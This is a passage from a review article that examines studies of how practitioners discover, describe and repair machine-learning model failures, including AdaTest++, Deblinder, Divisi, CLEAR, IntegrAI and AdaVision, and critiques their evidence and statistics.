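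Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five fill-in-the-blank prompts. They then recruited six practitioners from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, who each worked unsupervised for 30 minutes. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment model and had 13 ready-made topics, such as age and religion. The other three looked for wrong answers from a bot running on GPT-3.

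| Average per practitioner | Sentiment model | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passing tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |

That is about 0.8 failures a minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 that Rastogi and colleagues give for the original AdaTest. They note that the earlier participants had an easier task because they were given a specific topic and a set of starting tests. Nobody in the new study used the original tool, so the rate can't show whether the changes helped. Participants did use the fill-in prompts, which directly produced 37% of the failures.

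The paper's main result is that the failures participants found covered 26 topics, where a topic is a folder that a participant created. Some folders, such as "Catholic" and "IT work", name only a subject rather than a weakness like "Model cannot do Math", so 26 is not a count of confirmed weaknesses.

The recordings show more about where participants' ideas came from. One participant began with simple sums because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby. Another was looking for a different failure, saw the bot repeat a question back, and opened a new folder for such cases. A third decided that the sentiment model would "read negativity into the explanation" of any stigmatised situation and applied this idea to other topics. A request for sentences explaining someone's criminal history produced eight failures.

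### Looking for examples that agree

When participants tested their hypotheses, Rastogi and colleagues saw confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits existing beliefs or to give it too much weight. They note that *What Did My AI Learn?* had also reported it.

One participant wanted to know whether the sentiment model was biased against Mormons, and asked AdaTest++ for sentences that showed such bias. But "negative" is the correct label for a sentence that insults Mormons, so this test can't reveal a bias in the model. The participant needed neutral sentences about Mormons and, ideally, the same sentences about another religion for comparison. They partly recognized the difficulty, remarking that it was hard to approach "the line of bias" and still write a neutral statement. "There is a goldmine in here somewhere", they said, but they didn't know how to phrase the request.

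Two participants who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic made a different mistake. Their questions were fair tests, since the bot might have answered any of them correctly, but they didn't save the ones it got right. One kept adding operations such as "+ 5" to the same sum until the bot got it wrong. This is a good way to find where its arithmetic starts to fail, but only if the tester also saves the sums the bot got right. Without them, "cannot do math" looks just as plausible as "fails on long sums", and the pass and fail counts in the topic tree would be misleading.

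A tool could solve the arithmetic problem by saving every test automatically. That wouldn't help with the test about Mormons, because the participant never requested the sentences that could have disproved the idea.

Explanations of how a model works can also encourage mistaken beliefs. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 18 practitioners who build image classifiers. The practitioners often formed a hypothesis from one photograph and then checked it on others. Some wanted a summary, such as the share of photographs of a woodpecker species in which the model had relied on the cactus the bird was standing on. Such a summary would make it harder to remember only the photographs that fit their hypothesis.

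The researchers then built a tool that offered several kinds of visual and textual explanation, and ran sessions with 18 practitioners. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. Some misread the explanations and, because of confirmation bias, named the wrong bugs. All 18 had the tool, so the result doesn't show how many would have found the bugs without it. The study did check whether people's conclusions were right, which many studies of this kind don't do.

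### Hypotheses from crowdsourced reports

In an earlier study, *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to suggest the explanations first. The researchers trained a model to detect whether someone in a photograph was wearing glasses, and it was over 99% accurate. The workers looked at photographs it had got wrong and wrote down why they thought it had failed. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses. The researchers collected 163 of these reports.

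The tool, Deblinder, extracts key phrases from the reports and displays them on a map, with common phrases in larger type and related ones close together. A developer can group reports under a named hypothesis, then test it by finding more photographs that fit, for example on Flickr, and checking how often the model is right. The developer can also edit a photograph, such as by darkening a pair of clear frames, to see whether the model's answer changes.

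Cabrera and colleagues explain why the reports alone aren't enough. Like a slice made only of errors, the reports leave out the people with clear frames whom the model got right. More photographs would help with this. The workers' reasons are also guesses. The model might instead have been confused because the people with clear frames all wore their glasses low on their noses. Editing a photograph would help check this.

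Ten people with at least three years' experience in machine learning tried the tool. Eight were PhD candidates and two were software developers. The researchers asked them to form and test two or three hypotheses, and gave them extra photographs to try one of the tests.

| Hypothesis about when the model fails | Participants |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
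| Something covering the eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Oddly positioned glasses | 1 |

The paper does not report how many of these hypotheses held up. It describes the failures as consistent and backed by evidence, and takes the overlap between participants as a sign that Deblinder brings out the most common patterns in the reports. That inference is reasonable, but the overlap is weaker evidence about the model, because all ten participants saw the same map with the same phrases in large type. If the crowd workers had wrongly blamed thin rims, the participants would probably have agreed on that explanation anyway.

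A retraining experiment offers some indirect evidence. The researchers added 673 new photographs of people with clear glasses or covered faces to the training data. At almost every training set size, this improved the model more than adding 644 other new photographs of people with and without glasses, though the benefit shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the model had seen too few photographs of at least one of these groups, but the researchers added both groups together and measured performance on the general test set. They did not collect photographs of dark lenses, the second most common hypothesis.

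The recordings also revealed a misunderstanding that the table of hypotheses would not have shown. One participant didn't realise at first that every report was about an error. Someone who thinks the reports also cover photographs the model got right could badly misjudge what it means that many of them mention thin rims. Another participant initially thought that the reports were hypotheses written by other developers.

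### Where a group begins and ends

Three of Deblinder's users weren't sure how specific to be when describing a failure. One couldn't decide between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". The choice affects both how serious the failure looks and which data a team collects to fix it. Suppose a model errs on 30% of faces covered by hair and 2% of faces covered by anything else, and hair accounts for a tenth of all covered faces. Its error rate on covered faces is only 4.8%, which may not seem worth fixing. If a team collects photographs of covered faces anyway, about nine in ten will show something the model already handles well.

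Another participant started with a broad hypothesis and narrowed it if the tests didn't confirm it. This is sensible, as long as the developer tests the final version on new examples.

Some people using AdaTest++ struggled to divide their saved tests into smaller topics. They could sort by subject or by what the model did wrong, and sometimes gave up without finding a satisfactory way to organize the tests. One expert wanted to sort by both, which a single tree doesn't easily allow.

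Sometimes a dataset's labels are too coarse to isolate a suspected failure slice. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 machine-learning practitioners at Apple for *ANGLER*. One had worked on a model that seemed to fail depending on the length of a person's beard, but the labels recorded only whether the person had a beard.

*Divisi* avoids vague wording because it defines groups by exact rules, such as passengers in economy class who disliked the Wi-Fi. Even so, four of the 13 participants found groups of "neutral" passengers hard to act on. The researchers had reduced passengers' ratings to "satisfied", "neutral" and "not satisfied", and these participants wanted to leave the neutral ratings out or divide them between the other two categories. The groups also often overlapped. Nine participants used a map that showed the overlaps, and six of them used it to drop near-duplicate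 groups.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

People auditing the GPT-3 bot marked about four times as many tests "Not sure" as those auditing the sentiment model. Some questions had no single right answer, such as whether iPhones are better than Android phones. One participant told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but ignores the false premises. The sentiment model caused similar doubts when it gave a positive label to a sentence about a single mother working to support her children.

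Rastogi and colleagues argue that these cases show where the task itself needs a clearer definition. This is useful to a team still deciding what its product should do. The cases also make the number of failures less certain, because the participants were the only judges, whereas the original AdaTest study used outside checkers.

Some of the published failures are debatable. When someone asked for the best band, the bot said it was probably Radiohead. The paper classifies this failure as an allocational harm, meaning that a group unfairly misses out on resources or opportunities. But the instructions defined a failure as an answer that was very likely to be false, and many people would call this answer an opinion.

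In newer tools, a language model makes the first judgement. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses one language model to score and criticise another's answers, then groups the criticisms into recurring issues and shows how often each occurs. The researchers tested it on technical-support questions answered by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, with GPT-4o as the judge.

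With general instructions, the judge found no issues in 51.9% of Mixtral's answers. When the researchers gave it criteria designed for this kind of task, that figure fell to 18.5%. Someone looking at the dashboard would conclude that about half of Mixtral's answers had problems in the first case and about four-fifths in the second, even though the model hadn't changed.

The issues also describe what is wrong with the answers, not which questions lead to bad ones. The most common issue under the general instructions was "Omission of necessary details or steps", at 36.3%, followed by "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses", at 31.2%. These two sound similar, and a developer can't learn from either which questions to collect more of. Deblinder's creators made a similar distinction when they collected their reports. They asked why the glasses detector had failed, because the error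 itself was obvious, but for a captioning model they asked how the caption was wrong.

### Useful to people, but were they right?

Twelve practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR on three prepared datasets and filled in a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.33 for detecting issues they would have overlooked, 4.25 for saving time, and 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were most serious, and users asked for severity labels.

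About three-quarters of the participants said they would act on the output or consider doing so. Yehudai and colleagues did not check whether the participants' conclusions about the models were correct, so the ratings can't show whether acting on the output would have been wise.

The study of *Divisi* came closer to testing people's conclusions, because its participants had an analysis to do. Using survey answers from 129,880 airline passengers, they looked first for groups that tended to be dissatisfied, then for groups whose satisfaction a model often mispredicted. The model was wrong for 4.8% of passengers overall.

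Four participants were surprised that delays weren't a more prominent cause of dissatisfaction. One of them wrote a rule for passengers with long delays and compared it with the groups that Divisi had found. The comparison confirmed that delays mattered less than expected, and the participant gave up the earlier belief. Divisi made the idea easy to test because doing so took only one new rule.

Other conclusions were harder to verify. Three participants concluded that the model made more errors when passengers liked some parts of the flight and disliked others. Divisi displayed each group's error rate, so they could see which groups had more errors, but not whether the mixed ratings were the reason. Five participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations. Divisi had no feature for testing this, although it uses separate parts of the data to find and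 evaluate groups.

The researchers did not score anyone's conclusions, and they left for future work the question of whether such findings lead to better models or a better understanding of the data. Scoring many of the conclusions would have taken fairly little work. Exact rules define the groups, so the researchers could have held back some of the passengers and calculated the model's error rate for each group among them, without searching for matching examples or labeling them by hand.

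### Which failure to fix first

The practitioners at Apple had more possible failures than time to fix them, and wanted to start with those that mattered most to users. They learned of potential failures from complaints, user tests, and discussions with specialists such as accessibility experts. They also compared what people were using a model for with its training data, because they expected it to do worse on unfamiliar material.

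One participant showed an app to a few people and discovered that its model put every photograph containing a hand in the same category. The team had missed this in its own tests because most of the test photographs with hands did belong in that category. A slice discovery algorithm run on those photographs would probably have missed it too, since the model classified most of them correctly.

When practitioners suspected a failure, they collected similar examples to see whether it was systematic. They then considered how many users it affected, how often it happened and how bad it was, since some mistakes are much more offensive than others. One manager also wanted to help the users with the worst experience, even though fixing a more common problem might have raised the average further.

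These priorities can conflict with the size of the performance gap. Suppose a model fails on 5% of all requests, including 10% of those about travel and 40% of those about medicines. If travel makes up 30% of requests and medicines 1%, the travel failures affect 3% of all requests and the medicine failures only 0.4%. Under the 20-point threshold Johnson and colleagues used, only the medicine hypothesis would count as correct. A team might still fix travel first because those failures affect far more people, or medicines first because a wrong answer could hurt someone.

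Robertson and colleagues built the tool Angler for machine translation, where developers often can't read the output and professional translators are expensive. It collects sentences whose translations fail simple checks, for example by changing "2015" to "2051". It also groups users' requests by topic and highlights topics that are rare in the training data.

Seven machine-translation practitioners used Angler to decide how to divide a budget for human translators. Angler's simple checks were better for finding specific failure patterns, while reading sentences grouped by topic encouraged practitioners to think about what users were trying to do and how to support them. The budget was hypothetical, so the exercise is better evidence of how practitioners set priorities than of whether they chose well.

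## Testing whether failure descriptions help people foresee errors

A description of a model's failures can also help people who use the model but can't change it. If an image classifier often confuses two kinds of woodpecker, a birdwatcher who knows this can look more closely at woodpeckers and accept its answers for other birds.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations between people and AI systems and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. When the researchers replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible in this sense. Some users may have noticed the mistake and moved on, so the 79% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes people miss.

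Researchers have mostly tested failure descriptions on end users, such as crowd workers, and the results apply only partly to developers. An end user has to recognise during a task that an item fits the description, and then do better on it than the model. A developer who is deciding what data to collect doesn't need to do either, so a description that doesn't help end users could still help a developer. But if end users misunderstand a description, that is a concern for developers too, because they also have to work out which inputs it covers.

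### Warnings beside the examples

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 crowd workers in the United States and gave each 30 items to label. The workers had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite photographs or identify birds. For each task, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with warnings about where the AI was weak.

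The "AI" was a set of answers the researchers had prepared. The answers were right for 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak group, and one of five from another. For items from a weak group, the interface displayed a warning such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Task | Weak groups | Gain from AI with warnings over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
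| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points |
| Satellite photographs | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points |

The researchers conclude that descriptions can significantly improve the accuracy of people working with AI. But the significant gains in the table combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the warnings. People were not significantly more accurate overall with the warnings than with the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks. They weren't significantly more accurate with the AI alone than with no AI either, but that isn't enough to credit the warnings, because with about 25 people in each group, the difference between the AI with warnings and the AI alone could easily be due to chance.

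The best evidence that a warning helped comes from the woodpecker task. People could tell the two species apart fairly well without the AI, but did significantly worse when they saw its answers, because they trusted those answers. People who also saw the warnings avoided this drop. In the satellite task, people were about 90% accurate by themselves and corrected the AI's mistakes without needing a warning.

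The warnings did not help people with the weak groups of hotel reviews. This is surprising because there were only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, compared with 73% for always following the AI. Cabrera, Perer and Hong think participants didn't know what to do with the warning. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked much better than giving them an accuracy figure.

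They also suggest that warnings about weak groups made people trust the AI more on the ordinary items. For hotel reviews, the AI raised accuracy on those items by roughly 14 points without warnings and 21 with them, using the midpoint of each published range. The effect is plausible, but the study doesn't report a significant difference between the two conditions.

Two features of the study probably made the warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. Participants never had to match a description to an item, because the interface did it for them. The researchers also told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate, when it was right on only 73% of the items. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because both groups with the AI heard the same figure, but only one of those groups then saw warnings that corrected it.

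### Teaching people before they start

Mozannar and colleagues taught people about a model's strengths and weaknesses in advance. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had asked participants to identify and describe the groups of inputs on which a model did poorly, and only half of the descriptions were accurate. Participants who wrote accurate descriptions did significantly better afterwards. The researchers therefore built IntegrAI, which finds the groups and describes them automatically.

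IntegrAI looks for groups of items on which people rely on the model at the wrong times. It needs data about people's habits as well as the model's errors, and it measures how much a new rule would help on a group *N*:

$$G(N)=\sum_{i\in N}\left[\text{loss}_i(\text{current habit})-\text{loss}_i(\text{new rule})\right]$$

If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the gain is the number of mistakes the rule would prevent. Suppose people usually follow the model on 20 night-time photos and get 12 right, but would get 16 right if they ignored it. The rule "ignore the model at night" would have a gain of 4. If people already ignored the model at night, the gain would be zero, however many mistakes the model made.

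A language model then describes each group. The software looks for an item outside the group that fits the description well and an item inside it that fits poorly, and the language model uses both to revise the description. For one group of photographs, the first draft mentioned highways at night. After the software found a photograph of a busy city street, the revised versions specified that the highway was uncongested.

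The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from Faster R-CNN, an object detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. In each lesson, participants tried an example and learned whether they and the model had been right. They then saw the description of the group, more examples from it, and advice to use or ignore the model.

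| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with model, no lessons, advice shown during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They made no detectable difference on the exam questions.

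This is odd because the descriptions were much better for the exam questions. Participants might learn about "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", a group that most people could recognise. One description for the traffic-light task referred to "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car, so it's hard to see how anyone could use it to decide when to trust the detector. The practice and feedback may have helped more than the descriptions.

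Another group practised on examples from slices that Domino found, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues infer that their own lessons helped by more than making people familiar with the task. But scores after the two sets of lessons differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment can't show that the descriptions, or IntegrAI's choice of groups of examples, made any difference.

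The people without lessons had also seen some failure descriptions, because everyone received a card listing the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of input. The study therefore compares the lessons with a short list of descriptions, which makes a benefit harder to find. The list wasn't always useful, though. According to one entry, the detector was 62% accurate on photographs with one to four traffic lights, but a participant who could count the lights would already know the answer.

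Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the lessons didn't help with the exam questions. People were much less accurate than GPT-3.5 to begin with, and the model's one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty, so participants may already have known when to be careful.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues looked for other reasons in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. The lessons would have been pointless if the model's errors didn't form any patterns, so they began by defining what makes a pattern worth teaching. If *W* is the set of items the model gets wrong, *C* the set it gets right, and *G* the group that fits a description, then

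$$\text{coverage}(G)=\frac{|G\cap W|}{|W|}\qquad\qquad \text{error ratio}(G)=\frac{|G\cap W|}{|G\cap C|}$$

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in a group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group for each right one. In the 2023 study with warnings, the AI made eight errors in 30 items. Seven were in the weak groups, where it also gave three right answers, so those groups had a combined coverage of 7/8 (88%) and an error ratio of 7/3 (about 2.3). Anyone who learned to recognise those groups could have foreseen seven of the eight errors.

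A good failure pattern has a high error rate and covers many of the model's errors. "Difficult questions" might cover most errors, but it would also cover many questions that the model gets right. A very narrow group might have a high error rate but include too few errors to be worth remembering.

Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one answer in three wrong. They grouped MMLU questions by subject and used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with the skill it tests.

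| Model and questions | Groups that passed | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

So there were patterns to teach. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because all the maths subjects passed and together they include every maths question, so a user could just remember that GPT-3.5 was bad at maths. With GPT-4o, a newer model from 2024, a user who learned the only pattern that passed would be unprepared for almost nine errors in ten.

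The error ratio also has no finite value when a model gets every item in a group wrong. The researchers left out one maths skill with 0% accuracy because it would have been an extreme outlier. But a group on which the model always fails would be one of the easiest and most useful patterns for a user to learn.

More recent models still make recognisable kinds of errors. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), visual perception errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, according to labels that the researchers spot-checked but did not have human annotators validate. But like the issues that CLEAR lists, these labels describe the mistakes rather than the questions. If a model reads 95% of pictures correctly, the warning "it misreads pictures" could cover most of its errors and still have an error ratio of 5/95, or about 0.05. A user who ignored the model whenever it looked at a picture would discard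 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

### Whether software can find the patterns

Since the labels showed which groups were weak, Stringham and colleagues could test whether software would find those groups without the labels. The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. IntegrAI instead clustered the questions by their embeddings, and GPT-4o described each cluster. Another language model, o3-mini, scored how well the closest generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Its scores agreed closely with a person's.

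Direct prompting scored close to 4, a strong match, in several tests, while IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. Direct prompting's advantage varied a lot. When the methods had only the questions, direct prompting averaged about 3.6 across seven combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 2.86 to 4.47. IntegrAI averaged 2.9, though it did slightly better than direct prompting on the errors of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

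The biggest gap was on MMLU maths, where direct prompting scored 4.47 and IntegrAI 2.40. For abstract algebra, the description from direct prompting included field extensions and cyclic groups, while IntegrAI produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could describe most of the maths questions. But the scores don't penalise false patterns, so a method could score well and still produce warnings that cause users to reject good answers.

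Poor descriptions could explain why the lessons on exam questions failed, as the researchers suggest, but the case for this is weaker than the scores make it seem. Mozannar and colleagues gave IntegrAI the subject of each exam question, and several of its descriptions named the subjects plainly. Stringham and colleagues' user study used those descriptions and found a benefit. If the descriptions were good enough to help people there, their quality can't be the whole reason for the earlier failure.

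### Twenty people before and after the lessons

Stringham and colleagues' user study measured anticipation accuracy rather than team accuracy. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, 20 participants said whether they would use AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions and went through the questions again in a different order. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

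Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large compared with the variation between people (d = 0.88). The gain averaged 20 points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for those with one. Even after the lessons, some participants' accuracy was as low as 25%.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
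| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy rose for ten subjects, all of which the descriptions mentioned except business ethics. It fell for four subjects that the descriptions didn't mention, apparently because people applied descriptions of other subjects to them. For example, participants had learned that the model did well on sociology, and many seem to have assumed that it would also do well on moral scenarios, where their predictions of failure fell from 16 to 3. A description that is true of one group can therefore mislead people about a similar one.

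The study had no group that repeated the questions without the lessons, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But practice alone would hardly produce the pattern in the table, where accuracy rose by 74 points on global facts and fell by 52 on moral scenarios, so the lessons clearly changed people's answers. Using the same questions twice is a bigger problem for judging how much the lessons would help later. Someone who remembered a question about global statistics might notice when a lesson covered that topic and know what to answer next time, but still be unable to recognise other questions of the same kind.

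A more basic doubt is whether the scoring measured people's ability to anticipate the model's errors, as Stringham and colleagues say it did. The caption to their test screen describes the correct options as "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons, and an answer can match the lessons but be wrong about the model. For example, if a group has an error ratio of 0.5, the model gets two-thirds of the questions in that group right, so a participant who predicts failure on all of them follows the lesson perfectly but is wrong about the model two times out of three.

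The test also included five questions that none of the lessons covered, apparently added to the 15 used in the earlier study. The correct answer to these was that no description applied, which nobody could have known before seeing the descriptions. Accuracy on them rose from 0% to 63%. If the test did have 20 questions, these five alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points (0.63 × 5/20), which could be most of the reported gain. Scoring people's predictions against the model's real answers, on questions they hadn't seen, would be a much better test of whether they could foresee errors.

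The participants were doctoral students in language processing, whom the researchers knew, and their friends. In an earlier pilot with crowd workers, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. Their final participants probably understood the task better than most people would, and may have tried harder. Mozannar and colleagues had used crowd workers from the same website, though they screened them with attention checks. The difference in participants could therefore partly explain the contrast between the two studies.

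Written descriptions may still be better than the alternatives. In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) asked 24 people to match new texts to groups of a classifier's errors. They were right 79.2% of the time with descriptions and 62.5% with examples. In one experiment from *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), crowd workers guessed which wrong label an image classifier had chosen from five options. They were right 73% of the time with the photograph alone, but 63% when they also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier.

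### Why people can foresee errors without getting better answers

Stringham and colleagues didn't measure team accuracy themselves. They contrast their result with an earlier one from Mozannar and colleagues, who had different participants and let them see the model's answer and explanation. Still, there are good reasons to expect the two outcomes to differ.

Suppose a user has always accepted the model's answers, then learns to answer one group of questions without it. If *s* is the group's share of all questions, *h* the person's accuracy on the group and *a* the model's, then team accuracy changes by

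$$\Delta = s\,(h-a)$$

A warning therefore helps only if the person is better than the model on that group. A model with an error ratio of *r* has an accuracy of 1/(1 + *r*), so at the minimum of 0.5 it is right 67% of the time. People answering the MMLU questions on their own were right 52.8% of the time. If that figure held for every subject, a person who ignored the model because of a warning about such a group would be 14 percentage points less accurate on it than the model. The error ratio would have to exceed about 0.9 for ignoring the model to improve accuracy.

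On the traffic lights, people and the detector were almost equally accurate overall, so people had a better chance of correcting its mistakes. The woodpeckers were similar. The formula might also explain why showing advice during the exam questions seemed to reduce accuracy from 75.0% to 69.8%. People accepted the model's answer less often when they saw the advice (34% versus 40%), and may have replaced good answers with worse ones. But the drop in accuracy wasn't statistically significant after correction (p = 0.101).

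A user who can't answer a question may still benefit from knowing that the model probably can't either. They could ask a colleague, look it up, or leave it blank. Neither study offered these options, so team accuracy would not have measured this benefit. A study for a hospital or a law firm should include whatever people there would do when they distrust the model.

People may also be able to foresee errors when asked but not think about them while working. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and had a simulated AI judge whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI explained its answers with photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients. Some participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, while others judged the fat content themselves with the AI's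 help.

| Accuracy when the AI went wrong | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | 40% | 41% |
| Judging the fat content | 63% | 48% |

The explanations appeared equally good in the prediction task, but when people made the decision themselves, the photographs were much better at helping them avoid the AI's mistakes. Yet 63% of the people who made decisions preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

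The researchers suspect that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, which they can ignore when they only have to make a decision. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people talked through the decision task, eight preferred the photographs, as most participants in the prediction task had.

The best test of failure descriptions would measure both how well people predict the model's errors and how well they do the task with its help. But asking participants to predict whether the model is right before each decision may make them more careful. It would be safer to teach everyone the descriptions, then randomly assign half the participants to predict the model's errors and half to do the task with its help.

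## From a named failure to a repaired model

Unlike end users, developers can use a failure description to change the model. Papers on slice discovery, such as *CB-SLICE*, often call their slices "actionable" for this reason, but the word can mean little more than that the slices are tidy.

To test whether a hypothesis is actionable, someone has to use it to change the model. The hypothesis passes if the changed model does better on fresh examples from the named group without getting worse elsewhere. The improvement should also be larger than the same amount of work would have produced without the hypothesis, because almost any extra training data may help a little.

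Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, recommends reporting three results separately: whether a change repairs the failure that prompted it, whether it repairs related failures, and how it affects the score on held-out examples. The last of these is a net figure:

$$\text{net change}=\frac{\text{failures repaired}-\text{correct answers broken}}{\text{number of examples}}$$

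In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), the best of three edits repaired 48 failures and broke four successes in 765 episodes, a net gain of 5.75 percentage points. Rong He found a much worse balance in the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code after a failed task. A typical edit there repaired about seven of 58 tasks but broke about six, so it would have looked like a clear success to anyone who checked only the repairs.

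### Repairing a classifier with 600 photographs

Gao and colleagues tried to repair ViT-H/14, the stronger of the two classifiers they had compared. They took the 30 topics that people had found with AdaVision, such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and trained the model further on 20 photographs from each. They then tested it on 50 new photographs per topic. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 web photographs found with generic phrases such as "an image of banana".

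| Accuracy on | Before | After generic photographs | After AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, web collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 topics, Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other failure topics | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 contrasting topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet overall | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

Training on generic photographs, which anyone could have collected without knowing where the model failed, accounted for 9.9 points of the 18.6-point gain on the 30 topics. These photographs may have helped because web photographs may look different from ImageNet's, and because extra training on six categories may make a model more likely to answer "banana" or "lemon" in general. AdaVision contributed the other 8.7 points, though without the generic photographs for comparison it would have seemed to deserve credit for the whole gain.

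The contrasting topics check for a different problem. ViT-H/14 often labelled a lemon next to a cup of tea as consommé. If retraining had taught it to answer "lemon" whenever it saw a bowl or cup of brown liquid, it would have done well on the lemon topic and started to get consommé wrong. The researchers therefore tested it on consommé, black tea without lemon and 17 other topics of this kind, and found no drop. (The paper's appendix gives 91.2% instead of 91.9% for the final result, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

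The results on 12 other failure topics make it harder to tell what repaired the model. These topics, such as lemons with smiley faces drawn on them, covered the same six categories but weren't in the training photographs. The model scored 9.1 points higher on them after training on the AdaVision photographs than after training on generic ones, about the same gain as on the topics that people had named. Compared with generic training, though, the AdaVision photographs cut errors by half on the named topics and by about a quarter on the others. Some of the benefit was therefore specific to the named topics, and some probably came from training on difficult photographs of the six categories.

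The 600 generic photographs were mostly easy. ViT-H/14 failed on 1.3% of the photographs for a similar phrase, so it probably got about eight of the 600 wrong. A set of 600 unrelated errors from the same categories would have been a stricter comparison, because it would have shown how much the topics contributed beyond the difficulty of the photographs.

### When a fix creates a new failure

Ribeiro and Lundberg treat repair as a cycle in which the tester trains the model on its failures, then uses AdaTest to search for anything the training broke. For example, training a RoBERTa-Large sentiment model on neutral sentences about immigration led it to label even "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, as if every sentence on the subject were neutral. The next round of testing exposed this shortcut, and training on both neutral and non-neutral sentences about immigration corrected it.

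To measure the effect of the cycle, they repaired this kind of sentiment model and a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. They used CheckList's ready-made tests and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. The sentiment model failed 11 of 39 topics, and the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53.

For each model, the researchers chose six topics with high failure rates. They started with five examples per topic and repeated the cycle until new failures became hard to find. This took three or four rounds on average and produced about 42 sentence pairs per topic for duplicate questions and 56 sentences per topic for sentiment. They mixed these with an equal amount of the original training data to keep the model from getting worse at its main task.

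After training on all six topics, the duplicate-question model passed 11 topics it had previously failed and failed none it had previously passed. It hadn't trained on at least five of those 11. Thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, a program that writes altered versions of sentences, fixed two topics and broke one. CheckList's templates often broke topics too.

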